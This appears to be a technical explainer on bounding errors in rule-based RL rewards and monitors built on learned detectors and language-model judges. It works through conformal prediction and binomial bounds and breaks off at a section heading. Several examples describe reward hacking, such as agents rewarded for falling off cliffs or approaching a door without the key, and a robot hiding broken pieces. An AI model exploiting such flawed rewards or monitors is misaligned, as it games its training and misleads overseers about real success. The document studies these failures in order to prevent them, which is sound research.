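# Statistical guarantees for rule-based rewards built on learned predicates

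## What does it mean for a rule-based reward on learned predicates to be wrongly satisfied?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts according to a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that the total reward rises on average. A designer can define the reward by listing a few conditions that are either true or false, such as "the mug is on the shelf", and applying a fixed rule to them.

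A predicate is a yes/no condition. In a simulator, code can look up whether it holds. A robot in a real kitchen has only camera images, so a neural network has to judge the predicate from pixels. For written work, a language model has to judge it from the text. A learned predicate is one that a neural detector or language model judges in this way. A composite reward is one that a fixed rule computes from the outputs of several predicates.

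A composite reward built on learned predicates applies an exact rule to inputs that may be wrong. As a result, the rule sometimes evaluates as satisfied when it is not, an error called a false satisfaction. Statistical methods can limit the probability of this error. However, people use "the probability that the reward is wrong" to mean at least three different quantities, which can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same data.

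### Reward machines and monitors

In some tasks, the reward should depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot in an office should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if it picked up the coffee first. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) handles such tasks with a reward machine, a finite-state automaton that changes state as events occur and gives rewards along the way. In the paper's running example, the machine starts in a waiting state and moves to a second state when the agent reaches the coffee machine. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the decoration breaks and the episode ends without a reward.

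A labelling function connects the reward machine to the world. It takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation after it, and returns the set of predicates that are true at that moment. The machine receives only this set.

A monitor is a rule of the same kind that reports whether a run meets a specification, but it need not give a reward. Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to "and", "or" and "not". A temporal-logic monitor for a kitchen might check that the glass is always intact and that the mug is eventually on the shelf. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that any regular language, including variants of linear temporal logic, can be translated into a reward machine.

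When the predicates are exact, the rule tells us exactly what earns reward. In the coffee task, the agent receives a reward of 1 if and only if it delivers coffee without breaking a decoration. This clarity is a large part of the appeal of writing rewards as rules, but it depends on the event detectors behind the labelling function working perfectly. Toro Icarte and colleagues state this assumption at the end of their paper and call it unrealistic in many real-world problems.

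Li and colleagues show how the assumption fails using the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell, the robot puts the probability of gold at 0.6. If the labelling function reports "gold" whenever that probability is at least one half, digging there moves the reward machine into its "has gold" state, and the error carries forward into every later step. In their experiments, the true reward is available during training. Without it, the robot would receive the reward of 1 for delivering pyrite. They regard such noise as unavoidable when a labelling function works from images or other rich sensor data. For example, even if the traffic rule is precise, a self-driving car has to judge from obstructed cameras whether a pedestrian is crossing.

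### A robot, a mug, a drawer and a glass

Suppose a robot should earn 1 at the end of a run if the mug is on the shelf, the drawer is closed and the glass is not broken, and 0 otherwise. Three detectors, one for each condition, use the final camera images to answer yes or no. Let *m*, *d* and *g* be the true answers and *m̂*, *d̂* and *ĝ* the detectors' answers. The task is done when *m*, *d* and *g* are all true, but the robot collects its reward when *m̂*, *d̂* and *ĝ* are all true. False satisfaction occurs when the robot collects the reward although at least one of *m*, *d* and *g* is false.

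A detector can be wrong without the rule being wrongly satisfied. If the mug is on the floor and the shelf detector reports it as shelved, but the glass is also broken and the glass detector correctly reports it as broken, the robot still gets no reward, which is the right result.

False satisfaction concerns the rule as written, not what its designer intended. A robot that breaks a plate and hides the pieces in the drawer does satisfy this rule. Its owner can fairly object to the choice of rule, but no bound on detector error will fix that. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in reward machines generally, since the formalism does not prevent a designer from forgetting to penalise something.

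The same structure appears in text. A rubric might require that an answer cite a source, recommend no dosage and stay under 200 words. A program can count the words exactly, but a language model has to judge the other two items. A fixed formula then turns the three verdicts into a score. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for software agents. In its toy example, an agent must book a trip to Paris within a budget of $800, and if it flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, lands on 16 March and books the hotel from 15 March. The monitor extracts these facts by parsing structured fields and querying a language model, and a logic solver then establishes that the run meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule.

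The mathematical guarantee that Zhou and colleagues describe covers only the logical step. On one of their benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench, the monitor's verdicts matched the reference labels in 72% to 84% of cases, depending on which agent it was checking. They trace the remaining errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes splits the user's intent into the wrong conditions and sometimes misreads a fact. The reference labels are themselves the majority vote of three frontier models, one of which also served as the judge in this test, so the figures measure agreement with models, which may differ from agreement with the truth.

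### Three probabilities

Suppose people inspect 1,000 of the kitchen robot's runs and compare their findings with the reward each run received. The counts are invented.

| | Reward paid | No reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Task failed | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The reward was falsely satisfied in 20 of the 1,000 runs, so the overall probability of false satisfaction is 2%. The task failed in 400 runs, so the probability that the robot receives the reward given that the task failed is 20/400, or 5%. The robot received the reward in 560 runs, so the probability that the task failed given that the robot received the reward is 20/560, or about 3.6%.

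A simple identity links the three:

P(paid and failed) = P(failed) × P(paid | failed) = P(paid) × P(failed | paid).

Because P(failed) and P(paid) are at most 1, the overall probability of false satisfaction cannot exceed P(paid | failed) or P(failed | paid). An upper bound on either conditional probability is therefore also an upper bound on the overall probability, but the converse does not hold. For example, if a policy never completes the task and collects the reward in 2% of its runs, its overall probability of false satisfaction is 2%, as in the table, but P(failed | paid) is 100% because every rewarded run failed.

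Which of them matters depends on how the reward is used. Someone who plots average reward during training and reads it as a success rate needs the overall figure. In the table, the average reward is 0.56 and the true success rate is 0.60. The gap is the 6% of runs in which the robot succeeded but received no reward, minus the 2% in which it failed but received one.

The designer of a training signal has more reason to look at P(rewarded | failed), which is the average reward for a failed run. Here it is 0.05, compared with 0.90 for a successful run. The same probability matters for a safety monitor, where it is the share of bad runs that the monitor passes as good.

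An operator who ships the results of rewarded runs, or keeps those runs as training examples, without checking them again needs to know P(failed | rewarded). Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, a paper on automatic checkers of language-model reasoning, takes this probability as the target and calls it the selective error. Balaji's reason is that a deployed checker accepts everything that scores above a threshold, so the operator has to know how often an accepted output is wrong.

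A change in policy also affects these quantities differently. Early in training, the robot might complete the task in only 100 of 1,000 runs. If the detectors behave as before, the reward still goes to 5% of failures and 90% of successes, which gives 45 wrong rewards and 90 right ones. P(rewarded | failed) is still 5%, but the overall probability of a wrong reward has risen to 4.5%, and P(failed | rewarded) has risen from 3.6% to 33%.

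Holding P(paid | failed) fixed was a simplification, because the fraction of failures that are rewarded depends on the policy as well as the detectors. It is an average over different kinds of failure, and the detectors miss some kinds more often than others. Suppose that of the 400 failures in the table, 300 had the mug off the shelf and 6 of those were rewarded (2%), while 100 had a cracked glass and 14 of those were rewarded (14%). If a later policy has 100 mug failures and 300 glass failures, rewarded at the same rates, the total rises from 20 to 2 + 42 = 44, or from 5% to 11% of failures, even though the detectors haven't changed.

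For a single predicate, the counterpart of P(paid | failed) is the false positive rate, the probability that a detector answers "true" when the predicate is false. The miss rate is the probability that it answers "false" when the predicate is true. Papers on detectors often report specificity, sensitivity (also called recall), and precision. Subtracting each from one gives, respectively, the false positive rate, the miss rate, and the share of "true" answers that are wrong.

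In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) consider a sensor for the coffee machine with 99% sensitivity and specificity. Only 2 of the grid's 108 cells have coffee, so when the sensor fires, the probability that coffee is present is 65%.

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) studies a setting similar to the kitchen robot example. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, determines from rendered scenes whether the predicates "drawer open" and "window fully open" hold, and a reward machine uses its outputs to reward a simulated robot arm. A false "drawer closed" is therefore an open drawer that the model failed to detect. The table below follows from the per-frame prevalence, precision and recall that the paper reports.

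| Reading | False readings among all cases | False readings when the condition is false | Share of "true" readings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot's reward, table above | 2% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Kitchen robot's reward, early in training | 4.5% | 5% | 33% |
| "Coffee here" (Parac and colleagues) | 1% | 1% | 35% |
| "Drawer closed" (Parac and Ardon) | 3% | 10% | 6.5% |
| "Window not fully open" (Parac and Ardon) | 22% | 60% | 33% |

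The window reading is nearly useless. The window is fully open in 36% of all frames, and in 33% of the frames that the model classifies as not fully open. The drawer reading is better, but it errs more in the other direction, with the model classifying a closed drawer as open about a third of the time.

In the one task where the arm had to close both the drawer and the window, policies trained on the model's labels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% for policies trained on true labels. Parac and Ardon attribute the gap to errors in these two predicates. We can't tell from the success rates alone how much of the gap came from rewarding failures and how much from withholding reward for successes.

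### Calibration sets, exchangeability and calibrated scores

These probabilities can't be determined from the reward alone, so someone has to check what was true in a sample of runs and count the errors. The sample must not be used to train the detector, since a network usually does better on images it has already fitted. A calibration set is a set of labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure errors or set thresholds. Balaji uses 30% of the problems to fit the checker, 40% to calibrate it and 30% to test the result, and takes only one reasoning trace per problem because several traces of the same problem are not independent evidence. In the kitchen example, this means counting runs rather than video frames.

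A calibration set is informative about a new run only if the two are alike, and the usual assumption is that they are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, the examples are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are 500 runs picked at random without replacement from a log of 10,000, even though those runs are not independent.

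Exchangeability is a weak assumption, but it gives exact probabilities for ranks. If 99 calibration runs and one new run are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new run is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that it has the highest score is exactly 1 in 100. This holds for any distribution and any detector, however poor. Conformal prediction uses this fact to set a threshold with an error guarantee. Exchangeability is in doubt whenever the new runs come from different conditions, such as a kitchen with different lighting or a policy changed by further training.

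"Calibration" has a second meaning, in which a score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies: among all images that the detector scores 0.9 for "the glass is intact", the glass is intact in 90%. This property is useful, but it does not limit the false positive rate. If glasses survive in 90% of runs, a detector that scores every image 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but with a reward threshold of 0.85 it would pass every broken glass, a false positive rate of 100%. A developer can also only estimate calibration from finite data, so a score that looks calibrated on a few hundred images carries no stated limit on how wrong it may be.

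A guaranteed error bound specifies an error rate, a target for that rate and a confidence level, such as "with 90% confidence over the choice of calibration set, at most 5% of rewarded runs are failures". Such a bound is called a certificate when it is computed from a calibration set. It does not require the detector's scores to be calibrated or even sensible, but a bad detector makes a certificate harder to obtain, and sometimes none can be obtained. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports calibration error and certified thresholds separately for decision systems built from small language models. Most experimental runs produced no threshold that could be certified at a 5% error target from the original, unshifted data. With 60 to 350 answered calibration examples and 90% confidence, the observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3% for the bound to fall under 5%.

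## How can the error of one learned predicate be bounded?

The kitchen robot's glass detector turns the final camera images into a score, and the reward counts the glass as intact when the score is above a threshold. To bound the detector's false positive rate, a developer needs a calibration set of images of broken glasses, which are negatives for the predicate "the glass is not broken".

A developer can fix the threshold, count the negatives that score above it, and calculate how high the actual false positive rate could plausibly be. Alternatively, the developer can fix a target rate and use the negatives' scores to set the threshold.

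### Counting false positives at a fixed threshold

Suppose that none of 300 independent negatives scores above the threshold. The true false positive rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If *p* were 0.5%, 300 negatives would contain no false positives 22% of the time (0.995 to the power of 300). If *p* were 2%, this would happen only 0.2% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.5% but very hard to reconcile with a rate of 2%.

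Clopper and Pearson published an exact version of this reasoning in 1934. The number of false positives among *n* independent negatives follows a binomial distribution. After observing *x* false positives, the developer finds the rate *u* at which a count of *x* or lower would have probability δ:

P(Binomial(*n*, *u*) ≤ *x*) = δ.

The rate *u* is then an upper bound on *p* with confidence 1 − δ. With no false positives in 300 and 95% confidence, the equation becomes (1 − *u*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1.0%. One false positive raises the bound to 1.6%, and three, an observed rate of 1%, raise it to 2.6%.

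The 95% is a probability over random draws of the calibration set. The bound *u* falls below the true rate only if the set contains so few false positives that a count that low has a probability under 5% at the true rate. So the bound fails for at most 5% of calibration sets, whatever the true rate is.

This calculation works regardless of how the detector works, but the negatives must be independent and resemble the failures that will occur when the reward is used. For example, a bound computed from 300 shattered glasses doesn't apply to glasses with hairline cracks.

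### Setting the threshold by ranking scores

Split conformal prediction works in the other direction, from a target rate to a threshold. "Split" means that the calibration examples are kept separate from the training data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the standard proof, which uses only the ranks of the scores. The proof adapts to false positives as follows.

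Let α be the target false positive rate. The developer sorts the scores of the *n* negatives from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector reports "intact" only when a new score is strictly above this threshold.

If a new image of a broken glass is exchangeable with the *n* calibration negatives and no two scores tie, its score is equally likely to hold any of the *n* + 1 ranks in the combined list. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is *k* or lower, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). Because *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α), that probability is at least 1 − α, so the probability of a false positive is at most α.

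With 300 negatives and a target of 1%, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 297.99, so *k* = 298. The threshold is the third-highest of the 300 scores, and a new broken glass scores above it with probability 3/301, just under 1%. If the target were below 1/301, *k* would be 301, but there are only 300 calibration scores. The only threshold with a guarantee would then be infinite, and the detector would never report an intact glass, so each target requires a minimum number of labeled negatives.

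The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but the robot receives the reward less often. If the score is random noise, a threshold that passes 1% of broken glasses also passes only 1% of intact ones, so the robot is almost never rewarded.

### An average over calibration sets, or a bound for the one in hand

The conformal probability of 3/301 is an average over the random choice of both the 300 calibration negatives and the new image. But a developer has only one calibration set, and once it has fixed the threshold, the detector's false positive rate is also fixed and may be above or below the target.

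For a continuous score and independent examples, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, a result they credit to Vladimir Vovk. In this case, the detector's false positive rate follows a Beta(3, 298) distribution. Its mean is 3/301, just under 1%, but the true rate exceeds 1% for 42% of calibration sets and exceeds 2.1% for 5% of them.

The table gives the same calculation for stricter choices of rank. All rows use 300 negatives.

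| Threshold | Negatives above it | Average false positive rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-highest score | 2 | 1.0% | 42% | 2.1% |
| Second-highest score | 1 | 0.7% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Highest score | 0 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

The last column is identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound for two, one and no false positives in 300, so the two methods use the same arithmetic but give different guarantees. A developer can use the third-highest score if the average needs to be 1%, but has to use the highest score to be 95% confident that this particular detector stays below 1%. Using the highest score means rejecting more intact glasses.

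The average guarantee suits someone who recalibrates many detectors and cares about the overall error. A reward designer usually calibrates once and then trains on the same detector for millions of steps, so an unlucky calibration set affects every step. The high-confidence guarantee is therefore the better choice for reward design, and it is also the one that fits the definition of a certificate.

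### Graded errors and many candidate settings

Some errors are a matter of degree. A detector that outlines a spill on the counter may miss 5% of the liquid or all of it. Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee to such cases by limiting the expected loss, where the loss can be any bounded number that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. If the largest possible loss is *B*, the developer picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on the *n* calibration points is at most α − (*B* − α)/*n*. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example, a target of 10% with 1,000 calibration points and *B* = 1 becomes a working target of 9.91%. For the glass detector, with a loss of 1 for each false positive, the working target is 0.67%, or two of 300, which again sets the threshold at the third-highest score.

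The guarantee depends on the loss moving in only one direction as the threshold tightens. A stricter threshold can only lower the false positive rate, but it can raise the share of rewarded runs that failed, for instance when it removes more good runs than bad ones. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original algorithm can fail arbitrarily badly on losses of this second kind. The paper develops new guarantees for them and applies these to image classifiers that may abstain, among other tasks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that when the developer chooses from a finite list of settings, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of settings and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

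Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, generalises the high-confidence guarantee. The developer lists candidate settings and, for each one, uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target. A setting qualifies only if the test rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every qualifying setting meets the target. The method does not require the loss to consistently rise or fall as the setting changes.

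The method has to correct for the number of tests. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a language-model judge, all of them too error-prone, and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one bad prompt passes would be 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which means testing each prompt at 5%/20 = 0.25%. For a prompt with no false positives in 300 negatives, this raises the upper bound on the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 2.0%.

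For a single detector, the developer can avoid this penalty by testing thresholds in order from the strictest, each at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first failure. The developer has to fix the order before looking at the calibration data.

The choice of test matters a lot at the low error rates that rewards need. Angelopoulos and Bates use Hoeffding's inequality as their simplest example. With no errors in 300 and a target of 1%, it gives a p-value of 0.94, which is no evidence that the error rate is below the target. The exact binomial test and the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus test they recommend in practice both give 0.049 from the same data.

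### Which error does the threshold control?

The ranking argument bounds errors only on new examples that are exchangeable with the ones that set the threshold. If the threshold was set using only broken glasses, the argument bounds how often the detector accepts a broken glass, but not how often it rejects an intact one. If it was set using only intact glasses, the argument bounds only how often the detector rejects an intact glass.

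| Examples that set the threshold | Error rate that the guarantee limits | Error rate that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate false (negatives) | False positive rate | Miss rate |
| Predicate true (positives) | Miss rate | False positive rate |
| Both, pooled | Overall error rate for that mixture | Each of the two rates separately |

An error rate pooled over intact and broken glasses is misleading when few glasses are broken, because a detector that always answers "intact" has a low error rate despite accepting every broken glass.

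Angelopoulos and Bates give an example from content moderation. A model scores online comments for toxicity, and the operator wants to flag at most 10% of harmless comments, so the operator sets the threshold using only harmless comments. For a reward, the serious mistake is rewarding a failure, so the threshold has to be set using failures.

Calibrating each class separately can control both rates. The procedure returns the set of labels it can't rule out, which for a yes/no predicate may be "true", "false", both or neither. A reward given only when the procedure has ruled out "false" keeps its false positive rate below the target chosen for negatives. When both labels remain, the evidence is ambiguous, and a monitor could pass the run to a person.

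People often call a conformal threshold "90% reliable" without stating which class it came from. This omission can hide a lot, as one published reward function shows.

### A vision-language reward with a threshold from positives

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) studied agents that follow written instructions in Montezuma's Revenge, the 2D survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid navigation task. A vision-language model compared the agent's recent behaviour with the current instruction, and the agent received the similarity score as an extra reward. The models were fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which dates from 2021, so their error rates are of historical interest, but the paper's method for setting the threshold is still instructive.

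The extra reward made the agents worse. With two different reward models of this type, agents scored 49% and 41% below an agent that received a bonus for novelty instead. An agent with no extra reward scored 28% below the agent with the novelty bonus. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to false positives. The similarity scores stayed high when they reversed the order of the frames or changed an instruction from "do" to "do not do". In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

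One explanation of why false positives hurt more than misses treats the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. If the agent is rewarded for an instruction it hasn't carried out, the estimate is too high, because the agent still has to carry it out. If the estimate is never too high, the bias it introduces into learning has a known upper bound. Overestimates add a second term to this bound, and that term depends on the states the policy visits. A policy drawn towards overvalued states may collect more false rewards, which can increase the term further. This argument compares only upper bounds on the harm, so it does not prove that a false positive does more harm than a miss in every task.

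Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation in Montezuma's Revenge, using the game's internal state to produce rewards with errors they chose. All agents in the table below received a bonus for exploring. "Learning score" is the area under the reward curve, so agents that learn faster score higher.

| Instruction reward | Learning score | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
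| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small false rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later steps before earlier ones | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent with no instruction reward gets the same reward as one whose reward model misses every success. It still learned faster than either agent whose reward model gave false positives. In the last row, agents kept walking towards the door, the final step in the instructions, without first fetching the key.

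This is good evidence that false positives can be worse than having no detector, but the comparison depends on the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, agents never reached the exit when they had no instruction reward and always reached it when they had the perfect one, so a detector that missed every success would have ruined training. Missed successes do little harm when the agent has another signal to learn from, but they may be harmful when the composite reward is the only signal.

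To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the continuous score with a reward that the agent receives once, when the similarity passes a threshold. They set the threshold using a calibration set of true positives, meaning behaviour that does match its instruction, with 1 − α = 0.9. By the ranking argument, this can guarantee that the detector recognises at least 90% of new true positives, but it doesn't limit the false positive rate.

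The procedure as published sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the similarity scores, which would accept only about a tenth of true positives. To accept 90% of them, the threshold must be near the 10th percentile. The reported recall of 95% to 98% suggests that the actual threshold was low.

The paper's own test results show how little a bound on misses implies about false positives. All of these reward models used the same rule for the threshold:

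| Game and model | True positives recognised | Accepted cases that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, CLIP | 97% | 98% |
| Minigrid, CLIP | 98% | 73% |
| Minigrid, X-CLIP (trained on video) | 97% | 17% |

All three recognised more than 90% of true positives, as intended, but in the last row 83% of what the detector accepted was wrong. Even the 98% in Crafter did not hold in training. Huang and colleagues report that agents could still do badly with such a model, because false positives were common in situations unlike the test data.

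The full method, called BiMI, also reduces each reward by an amount that grows with how often the detector has been firing. Average performance rose by 67% for one reward model and 22% for the other, and the share of false positive rewards fell. This fall is an experimental result that the threshold does not guarantee. The method changed several things at once, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the threshold. Used alone, the threshold with one-time rewards raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 for one model but made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge.

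To guarantee against false positives, the team would have needed a calibration set of behaviour that fails its instruction. The reversed, incomplete and wrongly ordered examples from their own tests could have served, as long as the mix resembled what agents do in training. Setting the threshold at the third-highest of 300 such scores would give an average false positive rate of 1%, but would raise the miss rate.

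### Language-model judges that abstain

A language-model judge also produces scores, so the same methods apply. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu et al., 2025) used conformal prediction to put intervals around a judge's ratings on a five-point scale, designed to contain the human rating 90% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on a reading-comprehension task, one method's intervals contained the human rating 97% of the time but were 3.8 points wide, nearly the scale's full range of 4. Another method's intervals were 1.9 points wide but contained the human rating only 69% of the time.

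That shortfall is an average over 30 random splits of the data, and it is too large to come from an unlucky choice of calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates advise treating deviations beyond the predicted spread as a sign of a faulty implementation. A developer who uses a conformal method should therefore check its coverage on held-out data.

A wide interval is of little use for a reward, so it may be better for the judge to abstain when unsure. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) takes this approach for judges that decide which of two answers is better. It targets the share of accepted judgements that disagree with the human preference, which is the counterpart of P(failed | paid).

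The abstention rule starts by asking the judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. It averages the probabilities that the judge assigns to the first answer, *r*, and computes the entropy of the average:

*s* = −[*p̄* ln *p̄* + (1 − *p̄*) ln(1 − *p̄*)].

The uncertainty score *s* is about 0.20 when *p̄* is 0.95 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when *p̄* is 0.5. The judge's verdict counts only if *s* is at or below a threshold. If a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, *r* gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average *p̄* is then 0.5, so the comparison gets the maximum uncertainty score.

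For each candidate threshold, SCOPE keeps a running total over the calibration comparisons that the threshold would accept, subtracting α for each correct judgement and adding 1 − α for each wrong one. It chooses the highest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With a target of 10% and 500 accepted comparisons, up to 49 may be wrong. A Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence would allow only 38 at a fixed threshold.

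Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight judges from 2024 on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons per benchmark. They used half the comparisons for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest judges at a target of 10%.

| Benchmark | Judge | Error when it judges everything | Share accepted by SCOPE | Error among accepted |
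|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

The average error met the target in every case, but SCOPE accepted fewer verdicts when the target was stricter. At a 5% target, it accepted 1.8% of the smallest judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 7.2% of the largest judge's. On JudgeBench, a harder set of reasoning, mathematics and coding comparisons, it accepted only 2.3% of the smallest judge's verdicts even at a 10% target.

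These are averages, and the error can be higher with a single calibration set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, the smallest judge's error among accepted verdicts averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across splits, so the error was above 10% on many splits. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of accepted test cases.

A theorem by Badshah and colleagues does not hold as stated. They claim that the error among accepted judgements is at most α whenever calibration and test comparisons are exchangeable. A counterexample is a judge that is right half the time, with an uncertainty score unrelated to whether it is right. With α set to 10%, the ten calibration comparisons with the lowest uncertainty are all correct with probability 1/1,024. Their total is then exactly −1, so SCOPE finds a valid threshold. SCOPE rarely accepts verdicts from this judge, but when it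 does, half of them are wrong.

The proof has a gap where it swaps the new comparison with a calibration comparison while keeping the threshold fixed. The threshold depends on the calibration comparisons but not on the new one, so the new comparison isn't interchangeable with them. In ordinary conformal risk control, the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, which closes this gap. But SCOPE's running total can go up or down, as Badshah and colleagues note. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) identifies the same problem, that selecting which cases to accept disrupts exchangeability, and fixes it for selection rules that treat all examples, including the new one, symmetrically.

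With 1,000 calibration comparisons and an informative score, the flaw probably matters little, and the measured errors of 9.7% to 9.9% are consistent with this. It matters more for a weak judge or a small calibration set. A developer who needs a firm guarantee can test thresholds in a fixed order with Clopper–Pearson bounds, as an earlier method called Trust-or-Escalate does. In the SCOPE paper's comparison on MT-Bench, Trust-or-Escalate accepted 17% to 23% of verdicts, against 25% to 54% for SCOPE. The difference reflects both Trust-or-Escalate's higher confidence and its coarser uncertainty score, which had only three possible values.

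To use this kind of rule for a rubric item such as "the answer cites a source", the developer should calibrate on the "yes" verdicts alone, because only a "yes" earns reward. SCOPE counts errors in both directions together, which can hide wrong rewards. Suppose a judge's 100 accepted verdicts are 90 correct "no" answers and 10 wrong "yes" answers. The error rate among accepted verdicts is 10%, but every reward is wrong. Badshah and colleagues leave the extension from pairwise comparisons to single answers for future work.

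## How do predicate errors combine through "and", "or" and "not"?

The kitchen robot's reward depends on the glass, shelf and drawer detectors, so a bound on the glass detector's error alone doesn't limit how often the robot receives a reward after a failed run. Logic and addition are enough to combine error bounds for all three detectors into a bound for the whole rule, whether or not the detectors' errors are related.

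### Which errors can satisfy a rule

Suppose the robot receives its reward after a failed run. The rule joins its three conditions with "and", so all three detectors must have answered yes. The run failed, so at least one condition was false, and the detector for that condition gave a false positive. Every false satisfaction of an "and" rule therefore involves at least one false positive. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

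P(paid and failed) ≤ P(*m̂* true, *m* false) + P(*d̂* true, *d* false) + P(*ĝ* true, *g* false).

Statisticians call this the union bound. It holds whether the errors are independent or always occur together.

The same argument limits P(paid | failed). Let *f* be a detector's false positive rate and *w* the share of failed runs in which its condition is false. Dividing the inequality by P(failed) gives

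P(paid | failed) ≤ *w*ₘ*f*ₘ + *w*_d*f*_d + *w*_g*f*_g.

No share can exceed 1, so the plain sum of the detectors' false positive rates is also an upper bound, whatever mix of failures the policy produces. In the earlier example, 300 of 400 failures had the mug off the shelf and 100 had a cracked glass. If the two detectors' false positive rates are 2% and 14%, the weighted sum is 5% and the plain sum is 16%. If a later policy breaks more glasses, the rule's actual false positive rate can rise well above 5%, but it can't exceed 16% as long as each detector's rate stays the same.

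An "or" rule is easier to fool. If the rule accepts a mug that is on the shelf or in the dishwasher, and the mug is in neither place, a false positive from either detector is enough to satisfy it. The union bound again limits the overall probability of an error, but P(paid | failed) can be much higher than the detectors' false positive rates. Suppose 90% of the mugs that aren't on the shelf are in the dishwasher, where the shelf detector never errs, and 10% are on the floor, where it errs 10% of the time. Its false positive rate is 1%, but only the mugs on the floor fail the rule, so at least 10% of failures are rewarded. For an "or" rule, the developer therefore has to measure each detector on examples where every condition is false.

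"Not" swaps false positives and false negatives. If the developer buys a detector for "the glass is broken" and writes "not broken" in the rule, the rule is wrongly satisfied when the detector misses a broken glass. The developer therefore has to bound the detector's miss rate, using images of broken glass. A supplier's promise that the detector raises a false alarm on fewer than 1% of intact glasses limits only how often the robot is wrongly denied a reward.

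For a longer formula, the developer can move each "not" inward until it applies to a single predicate. For example, "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B", and "if A then B" becomes "not A or B". The remaining connectives are "and" and "or", and neither can change from false to true unless at least one of its inputs does. So a false satisfaction requires a false positive on a plain predicate or a miss on a negated one. A predicate that appears both ways, as in "exactly one of the two lights is on", needs bounds on both its false positive rate and its miss rate.

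| Rule | What a false satisfaction involves | Examples to calibrate on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A false positive on a part that is false | For each detector, cases where its own condition is false |
| A or B | Both parts false, and a false positive on at least one | Cases where both are false |
| Not A | A miss on A | Cases where A is true |
| If A then B | A miss on A or a false positive on B | Cases where A is true and B is false |

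The Paris trip in the FORMALJUDGE example has a rule of the last kind: if the agent flies, the hotel booking must not start before the day of arrival. The monitor wrongly passes a bad booking if it fails to detect the flight or misreads the dates so that the booking appears to follow the rule.

### Three detectors with 300 labels each

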